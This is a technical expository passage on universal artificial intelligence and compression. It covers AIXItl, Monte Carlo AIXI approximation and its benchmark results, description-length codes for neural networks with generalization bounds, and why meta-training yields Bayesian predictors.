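One way to make AIXI computable is to limit the mixture to programs of at most l bits and t steps, and leave the planning unchanged. Hutter rejects this because the planning still goes through every possible future. In chess, the agent would need about 2^l × t steps to outplay a t-step brute-force program, which is a very poor player.

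AIXItl searches through complete agents instead. Each candidate is a program that reads the history and prints an action together with a rating, which estimates the reward the program will go on to collect. The procedure is as follows:

1. Write out every string of a fixed length, l_P bits. Keep those that are valid proofs that some program's ratings never exceed its true expected reward under the universal mixture.
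2. Discard the programs that are longer than l bits.
3. Run all the remaining programs on the history. If a program has not answered after t steps, stop it and set its rating to zero.
4. Take the action that the program with the highest rating proposes.
5. Receive the next observation and reward, and go back to step 3.

Without the proofs, a program that always printed the highest possible rating would always win. No program can calculate the true expected reward, but one can approximate it from below, as with M. So if a program runs this approximation for a fixed number of steps and prints the total so far, its rating is provably not too high.

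Hutter proves that AIXItl's rating in every cycle is at least as high as that of any program within the limits l and t that has a proof of at most l_P bits. If a program within those limits could outperform humans and prove correspondingly high ratings, AIXItl would do as well. The theorem compares ratings rather than rewards collected, so it doesn't cover a program that acts well but can't prove a high rating. Hutter also points out that the highest-rated program may change from one cycle to the next, and that a program may play badly when it takes over another's half-finished chess game.

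Each cycle takes on the order of 2^l × t steps. With l = 100 bits (only about a dozen characters of code) and t = 1,000,000, the fast computer imagined earlier would need about 80 billion years for each action. Checking the proofs takes even longer, roughly 10³⁰⁷ steps for proofs of 1,000 bits (a line or two of text).

### The Monte Carlo approximation

In *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), Veness, Ng and colleagues built the first agent that approximated AIXI directly and could run on an ordinary computer. They replaced both AIXI's mixture and its planning with computable approximations.

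The agent replaces the mixture over all programs with an adapted form of context tree weighting, which averages exactly over trees that predict each bit from the bits just before it. In the adapted version, the trees use the agent's actions as context but do not predict them, so the counts change only when bits of an observation or reward arrive.

Full planning would take far too long even with this simpler mixture. In noughts and crosses there are 9 actions and 19,683 possible observations, so looking nine moves ahead means considering about 10⁴⁷ futures. The agent samples futures instead. It imagines an action, draws a response from the mixture, updates the mixture as if the response were real, and continues to the planning horizon. It records the total reward and repeats the process, usually several hundred times per move. At each point in the imagined future it chooses the action with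 the highest value of

average reward so far + C √(log T / Tₐ),

where the average is rescaled to make different games comparable, T is the number of samples that have reached this point, Tₐ is the number that then took action a, and C is a constant. The second term favours actions that the search has rarely tried. Beyond the part of the tree it has already explored, the search picks actions at random.

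Veness and colleagues then tested a refined version on nine problems. The table gives results for eight of them, with the resources the agent needed to play nearly optimally. For the last column, the agent sampled the same number of futures but chose every imagined action after the first at random.

| Problem | Cycles of experience | Search time per move | Average reward per cycle | Average reward without tree search |
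|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.06 |

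(Each problem has its own reward scale, so the rows can't be compared with each other.)

Tree search mattered most in Extended Tiger, a problem in which the agent has to find out which of two doors hides a tiger. The agent can hear the tiger only while sitting down but must stand up to open a door, so it has to plan several steps in the right order. Tree search made little difference on the other problems, and Veness and colleagues concluded that learning an accurate model mattered more than planning. Their agent did at least as well as two earlier learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every problem where they could compare results.

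Kuhn poker has only three cards, and the best possible average reward against this opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056. The agent needed five million cycles to reach it. The game's rules fit into a short program, but a context tree has to learn them one context at a time.

The ninth problem was a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent received only 16 bits per move, which told it about adjacent walls, ghosts and food in its line of sight, the smell of nearby food, and whether a power pill was active. Nobody knows the optimal strategy, so Veness and colleagues reported learning curves and described the play. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, and it improved with more experience and more search. It didn't learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long, empty corridors. This may be partly because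 its context tree looked back only 96 bits, which is less than four moves at 26 bits per cycle.

Like AIXI, the agent uses exact Bayesian averaging, favors simple models, and updates its beliefs within the futures it imagines. But it doesn't use AIXI's universal class of environments or plan exhaustively. It also plans only 2 to 12 moves ahead, which is too few for most exploration to show a benefit, so Veness and colleagues had to make it act at random some of the time.

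### Replacing planning with prediction

Later variants reduce or remove the search. In 2023 Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which predicts its own behaviour as well as the environment's. It keeps a second mixture, over possible strategies, and *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that each strategy gains weight when it correctly predicts what the agent does. For each possible action, Self-AIXI estimates the reward that would follow if it then behaved as predicted, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. As its choices improve, so do its predictions of its own behaviour and the estimates based on them. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* suggests that people plan in a similar way, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will end up following.

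Kim and Lee go further with an agent called AIQI, which has no model of the environment. It predicts the total reward over the next several steps directly from the history and a candidate action. They prove that, with suitable settings, its expected reward eventually comes as close as desired to the best possible. The proof requires that the agent's mixture include the correct predictor of its rewards and that the agent occasionally act at random. They also use their method to prove a similar result for a version of Self-AIXI, dropping some of the strong assumptions in the 2023 proof.

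Kim and Lee tested a version of AIQI based on context trees against the Monte Carlo agent on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid. AIQI did better in the same running time because it doesn't search. But in the grid they had cut the Monte Carlo agent's search to 40 samples per move, from 500 in the original training runs, and they note that the Monte Carlo agent can reach optimal play with far more computation. The comparison shows that AIQI needs less computation, but only on three toy problems from 2010.

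### Agents that model themselves

AIXI considers only computable environments. Since AIXI itself isn't computable, none of these environments can contain AIXI or another agent like it. Using a smaller class of hypotheses doesn't automatically solve the problem. Suppose two agents each keep a list of strategies the other might use. Adding the first agent's strategy to the second agent's list may change the second agent's own strategy, and the new strategy may be missing from the first agent's list.

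Meulemans and colleagues address this by having the agent average over whole universes that include the agent itself, so that a single mixture predicts both its observations and its actions. They show that a mixture with the required consistency exists, but it relies on an uncomputable oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle.

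This changes how the agent treats others like it. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits, describing two copies takes little more than 1,000 bits, while describing two unrelated agents of the same size takes 2,000. The prior therefore favours universes with similar agents, and the agent's own choice becomes evidence about what the others will do. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, such an agent can cooperate because it expects the copy to make the same choice, whereas standard game theory has both defect. Meulemans and colleagues warn that the same reasoning could make false beliefs harder to escape, because the agent may treat its own departure from a habit as evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

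*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from maximizing total reward to maximizing a much broader class of utility functions. Like the theory of Meulemans and colleagues, this extension does not make the ideal agent easier to compute.

### Why none of these agents is competitive

The guarantees require exact averaging over a class of environments that includes the true one. AIXItl searches a very broad class of programs but would take billions of years to make a move. Context trees are fast, but Veness and colleagues acknowledged that it was unrealistic to expect their agent to handle real images or sound. Today's leading agents start from neural networks trained on huge amounts of text and other data, then improve through reinforcement learning. They don't average exactly over an explicit class of environments. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin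 and colleagues, 2026), a report co-written by Hutter and Legg, accepts that theories like AIXI have not been the main driver of modern AI.

One answer is that AIXI was never meant to be an algorithm. Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls it a gold standard for practical programs and compares it to minimax, the ideal strategy that chess programs approximate. Genewein and colleagues compare it to thermodynamics, which doesn't tell an engineer how to build an engine. The chess comparison makes AIXI look easier to approximate than it is. Searching one move deeper usually improves a chess program's play, but each extra bit of program length doubles AIXItl's running time, and a useful program may need thousands of extra bits.

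Genewein and colleagues also argue that modern AI may be approaching AIXI by another route. Self-AIXI and AIQI suggest that a good enough predictor can do most of what AIXI does. If training a large network to minimize log loss on varied data produces an increasingly universal predictor, developers could add planning to get a general agent. This is a reason to expect much from the current approach, though developers had already adopted it for other reasons. Genewein and colleagues describe their arguments as neither complete nor conclusive.

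The argument depends on whether training makes a network predict like a Bayesian mixture. The ideal agent updates an explicit prior on one unbroken history, while a network learns by gradient descent on batches of separate sequences. Meulemans and colleagues consider training networks to reliably approximate Bayesian prediction from a prior that favours simplicity an open problem, especially when the future differs from the past.

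## How many bits does a neural network need to describe its data?

An image classifier's weights can take thousands of times more bits than the labels it learns to predict, so sending the weights does not compress the labels. But a receiver who can repeat the training doesn't need to be sent the weights, and a good network then compresses its data very well. Researchers have also used code lengths of this kind to put an upper limit on how much worse a language model can do on new text than on its training text, and to measure how much a model can learn from a dataset.

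### One best model or a weighted average

The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, is to choose the model that minimizes

L(model) + L(data | model),

where L(model) is the length of the model's description in bits and L(data | model) is the model's total log loss on the data. A more complicated model is worth choosing only if it saves more bits on the data than it adds to the description.

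If L(model) is the model's Kolmogorov complexity K, the model has prior weight 2^(−K) in Solomonoff's mixture, and minimizing the sum finds the largest term in the mixture. MDL predicts with that one model, while the universal prior M averages over all the models in the mixture.

The three sources from the first section ("all zeros", "alternating" and "fair coin", with prior weights 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2) show how MDL differs from the mixture. After 0000, "all zeros" needs 2 bits for the model and none for the data, while the coin needs 1 + 4 = 5 bits. The smallest total is 2 bits, compared with 1.83 for the mixture. After only the first 0, all three sources have a total of 2 bits. The mixture then gives another 0 a probability of 1/2. MDL may choose any of the three sources, and if it chooses "alternating", it gives another 0 a probability of zero.

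Such mistakes eventually stop. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression*, credit Jan Poland and Marcus Hutter with proving that MDL's total expected squared error is finite if the true source is among the models. But their upper limit on this error is much higher than the one for M. For a source with a 20-bit program, it is about 21 × 2²⁰, or 22 million, compared with about 14 for M. Li and colleagues show that for some sets of models, MDL's error actually grows in proportion to 2^K.

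MDL also needs a code for the models. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that we can turn any prior into a code that gives the most probable models the shortest descriptions. A short description therefore means little until we choose a code, and there are several candidates for neural networks.

### Sending the weights or repeating the training

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compared these codes on a task where a sender must transmit the labels for a set of images to a receiver who already has the images. With ten equally likely classes, each label takes log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The total is 199 kilobits for MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and 166 kilobits for CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs.

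A two-part code sends a trained network's weights, then the labels encoded using the network's predictions. At 32 bits per weight, sending a network with a million weights takes 32 million bits, about 200 times as many as sending the CIFAR-10 labels without a model.

Most weights don't need 32 bits of precision. A variational code specifies them only roughly, by a probability distribution β. The sender and receiver agree on a prior distribution α in advance, and the cost is

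KL(β ‖ α) + expected log loss on the labels,

where KL(β ‖ α), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log₂(β/α) over weights drawn from β. A weight whose distribution stays the same as the prior costs nothing. One that has to be accurate to a sixteenth of the prior's width costs three or four bits. The sender still transmits particular weights, but chooses them from β using the bits of some other message in place of random numbers. The receiver can work out those bits afterwards, so they don't count towards the cost. Researchers call this the bits-back argument.

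A prequential code, based on an approach to statistics that Philip Dawid published in 1984, doesn't include the network's weights. Instead, the sender and receiver do the same training, as with the Wikipedia compressor tufazip, here starting from the same network and random seed. The sender encodes the first few labels as if all classes were equally likely, then encodes each later block using the predictions of the network trained on all the labels sent so far. The code length is the total log loss of these predictions.

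The table gives Blier and Ollivier's results. The figures marked "over" count only the weights, without the labels.

| Code | MNIST, kilobits | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10, kilobits | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Two-part, pruned and rounded weights | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
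| Two-part, random subspace | over 9.3 | 90% | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

(The paper's text gives slightly different variational results, including 24.1 kilobits for MNIST. The subspace method trains only 290 numbers for MNIST and 2,900 for CIFAR-10, and a random matrix expands them into a full set of weights.)

The prequential code was half as long as the variational code on CIFAR-10 and less than a fifth as long on MNIST. This surprised Blier and Ollivier, because of the two methods, only variational training minimizes its code length directly. The prequential results also show that accurate networks can compress well, although the networks that compressed best under the variational code were small and not very accurate.

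Blier and Ollivier suggested several possible causes but did not settle on one. The optimizer may not find the best β. Even the best β may be a poor fit, because the distribution it defines treats every weight as independent. For example, reordering the 200 units in a hidden layer leaves the network's output unchanged, so there are 200! equally good sets of weights. A distribution centred on one of them wastes about 1,245 bits. An exact Bayesian average over the weights might also do worse than ordinary training. They doubted that the choice of prior mattered much, since several priors gave similar results.

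No code can compress random labels, except by a few bits through luck. An ordinary network can still memorize them and reach 100% accuracy on its training set. When Blier and Ollivier gave MNIST images random labels, the variational code was as long as one that used no model, and the weights held no information about the labels.

### The area under the learning curve

The prequential code length covers both the data and what the network learned from them. Subtracting the final network's log loss on the same data gives an estimate of how much the network learned. On a graph of the loss during training, this estimate is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses this area as the description length of the final model.

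Suppose a network predicts 5,000 yes-or-no labels, training on each one after predicting it. The table shows its average loss in bits per label for three kinds of data.

| Labels | Partly predictable | Coin flips | Simple alternation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2,001–3,000 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3,001–4,000 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4,001–5,000 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
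| **Prequential code length** | 2,900 bits | 5,000 bits | 20 bits |
| **Total at the final loss** | 2,000 bits | 5,000 bits | 0 bits |
| **Area above the final loss** | 900 bits | 0 bits | 20 bits |

The coin flips have the longest code, but there is nothing to learn from them. The alternation has a pattern that takes only 20 bits to learn. If the network trained on the coin flips repeatedly until it memorized them, its final loss would be zero and the area would be 5,000 bits, the amount of information it had stored.

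Finzi and colleagues warn that the area is only a rough estimate of the model's description length. Both totals are upper bounds, so subtracting one from the other can give a number that is too low. The subtraction also assumes that the order of description doesn't matter, which can fail when programs have a time limit.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that the prequential regret relative to the final network is, on average, at least the length of its weights' description in an ideal code, which gives the shortest descriptions to the weights that training produces most often. The proof requires the network to give its training labels at least as high a probability as someone could assign knowing only the images, the final weights and the training procedure. This condition fails if the network fits the data badly or if its weights almost completely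 determine the labels, and nobody can check it directly for a deep network.

Yang and colleagues also trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 and found a correlation of 0.92 between regret and how much worse each network did on new images than on its training images. For an existing estimate of the information in the weights, the correlation was only 0.25. Part of regret's success is unsurprising, because when a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, its regret is nearly the whole prequential code length, which is a sum of losses on images the network had not yet trained on.

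### Shorter codes for the network itself

A prequential code describes a model wastefully because it also encodes the exact training data, including the noise. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a "student" network on its own generated text. The student produces a numbered list of candidate texts from pseudorandom numbers that the receiver can reproduce. The sender uses a "teacher" network, trained on real data, to pick a candidate, and transmits only that candidate's number. Both sides then train their copies of the student on the chosen text. The selection method gives the chosen texts the same distribution as the teacher's own output.

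Each message takes about KL(teacher ‖ student) bits, so it is short when the two networks nearly agree. If the teacher gives a symbol a probability of 0.9, the student gives it 0.8, and only one other symbol is possible, the message takes about 0.05 bits. Encoding the symbol itself with the student's predictions would take 0.52 bits on average. Each message also has a small overhead, which is negligible if the message covers a large batch of text.

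In tests on networks with 100 million weights, the code needed 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token (a word or piece of a word, a character, or a pixel) than prequential coding. Its total length was less than 4 bits per weight, whereas the prequential code was longer than the uncompressed weights. Qiu and colleagues also found that larger networks needed fewer bits to reach the same loss because they learned more from each token, whereas a stored file of weights would have grown with the size of the network.

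Measuring this code length takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. Sending a network this way could take far longer, because the number of attempts needed to find a suitable candidate grows exponentially with the message's length. The code describes the student rather than the teacher, and it never gets shorter when the student forgets something.

### From short codes to generalization bounds

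Short descriptions matter for prediction because there are few of them. If someone tries enough models, one will fit the training data by luck, but this is unlikely to happen among the small number of models with short codes. If h is a model with a code of L(h) bits, and n independent training examples each have a loss between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ

expected loss ≤ training loss + √[(L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

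The proof gives each model h a share 2^(−L(h)) of the allowed failure probability δ, so the bound covers all models at once. With a million examples and δ = 0.01, the bound exceeds the training loss by 0.19 for a model with a 100,000-bit code and by 0.06 for one with a 10,000-bit code.

Language models need a different formula, because the tokens in a text are not independent. Qiu and colleagues use

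expected loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C,

where V is the number of possible tokens, Σ depends on how much the loss varies, and C is roughly L(h) ln 2 divided by the number of training tokens. Losses here are in nats, and the expected loss is for a slightly smoothed version of the model, which gives every token some minimum probability.

Suppose V is about 50,000 and a model trains on 20 tokens per weight, a common choice for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of computation. The term C ln V then adds about 2.2 bits per token to the bound at 4 bits per weight, and about 0.5 at 1 bit per weight. A uniform guess would lose 15.6 bits per token, so the bound could still give a useful guarantee in either case.

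The previous best bounds for models trained in this proportion came from rounding each weight to 4 bits. Qiu and colleagues obtained tighter bounds for models of up to billions of weights, even when they assumed that rounding did not worsen the models' performance. Their bounds also improved with model size, because the code length per weight fell. If that trend continues, the bound on the gap between performance on training text and on new text will approach zero. When they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was lowest after about one pass, then rose as the model began to memorize the text.

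These guarantees apply only to new text from the same source as the training data. Like a test on held-out data, they don't show how much lower a better predictor's loss could be.

### Objectives that lead to the shortest program

None of these codes is tied to Kolmogorov complexity. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025), by Shaw and colleagues, makes that connection by changing the prior over weights. A transformer with enough resources can simulate any program, so the prior can favour weights that compute functions with short programs. The paper proves that asymptotically optimal codes of this kind exist for transformer encoders, meaning that the best code length comes within a constant of the shortest program's length as the limits on the network's size and running time increase. It also constructs variational codes with this property, which give an objective that a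 network can be trained on.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a related result for weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks a network's weights slightly at each training step. The theorem covers transformers that run the same layer over and over and store each weight to a fixed precision δ. Let N(f) be the smallest possible sum of |weight/δ|^p over all such networks that compute a function f, where p is at least 1. Then

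N(f) ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. The logarithm appears because most of the information lies in which weights are not zero, and specifying the position of each one takes about log₂ K(f) bits. A function with a complexity of a million bits would need roughly 50,000 non-zero weights, if the formula is already accurate at that size.

Both results describe the best possible weights but do not show that gradient descent finds them. In general, no algorithm can compute Musat's minimum. If one could, it would give lower bounds on K that grow without limit, which no program can do.

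### When the minimum is only approximate

Training never finds the exact minimum of the total description length. According to Li and colleagues, the total squared error still stays finite if training misses that minimum by a fixed number of bits, but this is not guaranteed if it misses by a fixed percentage, however small.

Suppose the data are fair coin flips, and a learner may choose any model whose total number of bits is within 1% of the minimum. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.55 uses 1.007 bits per flip on average instead of 1, so the learner can keep using it indefinitely, even though its probability is off by 0.05 on every flip. If the total had to be within 100 bits of the minimum, the learner could no longer choose this model after about 14,000 flips.

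The objective must also count the full length of the model's description. If the learner minimizes λL(model) + L(data | model) with λ below 1, it can store the coin flips in the model, where each bit counts as only λ bits, and then predict the next flip with complete, unjustified confidence. Li and colleagues prove that missing the minimum by a fixed C bits is safe for every λ of at least 1.

The guarantee weakens quickly as C grows, because the limit on the total error is proportional to 2^(C/λ). At λ = 1, a miss of 20 bits multiplies the limit by about a million, and Li and colleagues show that this growth is nearly unavoidable in the worst case. A neural network that loses slightly more than necessary on every symbol falls further behind as the data grow, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will predict well. Its predictions may still be good, because the negative result establishes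 only that some learner within the allowed percentage fails, and gradient descent may not produce the models that cause the failure.

### Structure and apparent randomness

Finzi and colleagues apply the same principle to the data instead of the model. They consider every program P that can both sample from a distribution and calculate its probabilities within T steps, and choose the one that minimizes

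|P| + E[−log₂ P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length and X is a randomly drawn dataset. The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure that a learner with this time limit can extract. Its expected log loss is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to the learner.

Coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program models them as well as possible. The output of a pseudorandom generator also has almost none, because a fast learner can't distinguish it from coin flips. Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of this output is close to a constant and its time-bounded entropy is close to its full length.

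One test of these ideas used cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change according to a simple fixed rule. A transformer was given a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row's state after 48 steps. Under rule 15 it quickly learned to predict perfectly, so both quantities were low. Under rule 30 it learned nothing, and the result looked completely random. Under rule 54 its loss fell slowly throughout training, which indicated high epiplexity. The programs for the three rules are almost equally short, so K does not distinguish between them.

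Kinds of natural data also differ in how much a model learns from them. Qiu and colleagues trained a model on several kinds of data, using 5 billion tokens of each. Their requential code was longest for text, shorter for images, and very short for random or endlessly repeating strings. Images were harder to predict than text, but the model learned less from them. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, not whether that structure will help with a particular task.

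Mathematicians can't yet prove much about data with high epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues show that, if one-way functions exist, the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. For a gigabyte, that guarantees only a few dozen bits, up to a constant factor, while trained models appear to extract millions of bits.

### Data order, training methods and the gap to K

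The order of the data can change all of these measurements. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on chess games with either the moves or the final position written first. Reconstructing the moves from the final position is hard, whereas the reverse is easy. With enough computation, putting the position first gave both a higher time-bounded entropy and a higher epiplexity.

The training method also affects code length. Blier and Ollivier's best network for CIFAR-10 compressed much better with data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and batch normalization, which stabilizes training, than the same kind of network without them. Large networks can also compress poorly at the start of training. After 1,000 images, this network already needed less than 3.32 bits for each new label, but it took 5,000 images to make up for the extra bits it had used early on. Switching between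 networks during training reduces this problem. A long code may therefore result from a poor choice of network or training method rather than from complicated data.

A learner's prequential code length plus the length of its training program is only an upper bound on K for the labels given the images, however good the learner is. A better network or a different order of the examples can lower the bound, but, as with the Hutter Prize records, nobody can tell how far it is above K.

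## Why should training on many tasks make a network a Bayesian predictor?

A network trained on sequences from many different sources, with no labels saying which source produced each sequence, minimizes its expected log loss only if it predicts exactly as a Bayesian mixture of those sources would. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) derives this result, which is a main reason to think that ordinary training could approximate Solomonoff induction. However, real training stops short of the minimum. A network whose expected loss is a hundredth of a bit per sequence above the minimum predicts almost optimally on average, but it could still fail badly on a source that was rare in training.

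### The theorem

Meta-training repeats three steps:

1. Draw a source at random, choosing source i with probability wᵢ.
2. Let the source generate a sequence of n symbols.
3. Clear the network's memory, have it predict the symbols one by one, and adjust its weights to reduce the total log loss.

Step 2 produces a sequence x with probability ξ(x) = Σ wᵢμᵢ(x), where wᵢ is source i's share of the training data and μᵢ(x) is the probability of x under that source. This is a Bayesian mixture with prior weights wᵢ. The training sequences are therefore samples from the mixture, even though nobody has calculated it.

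Let ρ(x) be the probability that the network gives to the whole sequence x. The network's expected log loss exceeds the mixture's by

Σ ξ(x) log₂(ξ(x)/ρ(x)) = KL(ξ ‖ ρ),

where the sum runs over all sequences that the sources can produce. To see that this is never negative, use the fact that ln z ≤ z − 1 for every positive z, with equality only at z = 1. Setting z = ρ(x)/ξ(x) gives

Σ ξ(x) ln(ρ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ Σ ρ(x) − Σ ξ(x) ≤ 0.

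The left side is the negative of the excess loss, up to a change of units. So the excess loss is at least zero, and it is zero only if ρ(x) = ξ(x) for every x. A network that matches the mixture on whole sequences also matches it on each next symbol, because next-symbol probabilities are ratios of sequence probabilities.

Training can produce Bayesian updating without anyone applying Bayes' rule. In the earlier example of three sources, suppose that 400 training sequences are all zeros, 400 alternate 0101…, and 800 come from a fair coin. About 600 of these sequences begin with 00: all 400 from the first source, none from the second and about 200 from the coin. About 500 of the 600 continue with another 0. A network that learns this frequency predicts a 0 with probability 5/6 after 00, the same probability the mixture gave. Sources that fit 00 badly rarely produce sequences that begin with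 it, so the training sequences that begin with 00 already contain the sources in the right proportions. Ortega and colleagues describe such data as implicitly filtered by Bayes' rule.

After training, the weights stay fixed. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) points out that the network then adapts to a new sequence through its activations alone, which is in-context learning. This adaptation is also amortized inference, because the work of inferring the source happened during training.

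The argument also applies to other ways of scoring predictions. *Learning to Infer* (Li and Yang, 2026) trains networks to estimate an unknown quantity from a dataset. If the score is squared error, the best possible network outputs the posterior mean, the average of the quantity's possible values weighted by their probability given the data.

The proof does not require the sources to be simple. If the sources are all the computable ones, with weights proportional to 2^(−K), the best predictor is Solomonoff's mixture. This is why researchers have trained networks on the output of random programs.

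### Coins of unknown bias

For each training sequence, pick a coin whose probability of heads, θ, is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. The mixture's probability for a particular sequence of h heads and k tails is

∫₀¹ θ^h (1 − θ)^k dθ = h! k! / (h + k + 1)!

The predicted probability of heads is the value for one more head divided by the value so far. This simplifies to (h + 1)/(h + k + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the best prediction is 8/12, or about 0.67.

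This is lower than the 0.7 in the data because of the coins in the training mix. About one training sequence in 11 has exactly 7 heads in its first 10 tosses, and the average bias of the coins behind those sequences is 2/3. A different mix of coins leads to a different rule:

| Coins in training | Best probability of heads after 7 heads in 10 |
|---|---|
| Every bias equally likely | 0.67 |
| Biases near 0 and 1 more common, as the KT estimator assumes | 0.68 |
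| Half with bias 0.2, half with bias 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Fair coins only | 0.50 |

Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network with 20 memory cells on 100,000 sequences of ten coin tosses. Its internal states formed a grid that closely resembled the grid of head and tail counts that Laplace's rule uses. In the grid of counts, a head followed by a tail leads to the same point as a tail followed by a head.

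Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, ran a broader test on ten prediction tasks with known Bayesian solutions. The trained networks' predictions were "virtually indistinguishable" from the exact ones. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, changed the coin's bias at unannounced moments, which makes the problem harder because a Bayesian predictor has to average over possible switching times as well as biases. The best recurrent networks and transformers still came close to the exact algorithms. Their total log loss differed by around 0.01 nats over 256 symbols, according to *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*.

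### What the argument assumes

The theorem identifies the best predictor. A trained network will match it only if the network can represent the mixture, training finds the right weights, the training data is unlimited, and the test sequences come from sources in the training mixture.

Genewein and colleagues prove that a predictor without memory generally can't represent the mixture, however large it is, because the mixture's weights depend on the past. The amount of memory needed depends on the sources. If only the numbers of heads and tails matter, a predictor of ten coin tosses needs to distinguish only 55 pairs of counts, rather than 1,023 possible pasts. If the exact order of the symbols matters, the number of cases can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. Computing time can also be an obstacle. If a pseudorandom generator is secure, no network that runs fast can match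 the mixture over its seeds.

Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training reaches the minimum. The assumption held well on the simplest tasks, where Mikulik and colleagues found that separate training runs all converged to nearly the same Bayesian predictor. But on sequences from coins whose bias changed, Genewein and colleagues found that some runs did noticeably worse than others.

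With limited data, a network can fit accidents of its training set. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, analyse a simplified transformer that reads pairs of inputs and outputs and predicts the output for a new input. They split its expected squared error into two parts. One is the uncertainty that even the exact Bayesian predictor has after seeing only a few pairs. The other, which they call the Bayes gap, is the error the network adds, and its expected value is at most of the order of

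m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N,

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here m is the number of features the network learns, N is the number of training sequences, p is the number of pairs in each, d is the dimension of a pair, and α measures how smooth the function to be learned is. A network with more features can represent the mixture better but needs more data. Longer sequences shrink the middle term but not the last one, presumably because a thousand pairs from one source reveal little about the others.

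Finally, the guarantee covers only sources in the training mixture, because a source with zero prior weight keeps zero weight after any amount of data. Wakayama and Suzuki show that if only the distribution of inputs changes, their upper bound on the Bayes gap rises in proportion to the size of the change. Genewein and colleagues trained networks on sequences of 256 symbols and tested them on sequences of up to 4,096. Every type of network fell further behind the exact algorithm as the sequences grew.

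### Too few training sources

A real training set contains a finite number of sources, so the mixture with the lowest training loss covers only those. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) calls this mixture the memorizing predictor. Its generalizing predictor averages over the whole distribution from which the training sources came. If the training set had only two coins, with biases 0.2 and 0.8, the memorizing predictor would predict heads with probability 0.80 after 7 heads in 10 flips, even if coins of every bias exist outside the training set.

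Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* that transformers don't always become memorizing predictors. Each task was a linear rule with eight unknown coefficients, which the transformer had to infer from up to 16 noisy examples. With up to about 64 different rules in training, the transformer behaved like the memorizing predictor and did badly on new rules. With more rules, it had a higher training loss than the memorizing predictor but did much better on new rules. Above a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, further training on the same rules brought it closer to the generalizing predictor.

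So the transformer succeeded on new tasks because it did not fully minimize its training loss. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a related effect in transformers trained to predict draws from urns, each with its own mix of balls. For intermediate numbers of urns, the transformers first approximated the generalizing predictor and later the memorizing one, which brought them closer to the theorem's ideal but made them worse at predicting draws from new urns. They explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. The memorizing predictor has a lower loss but is more complex, and the lower loss outweighs the complexity only after more training.

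### Nearly perfect training

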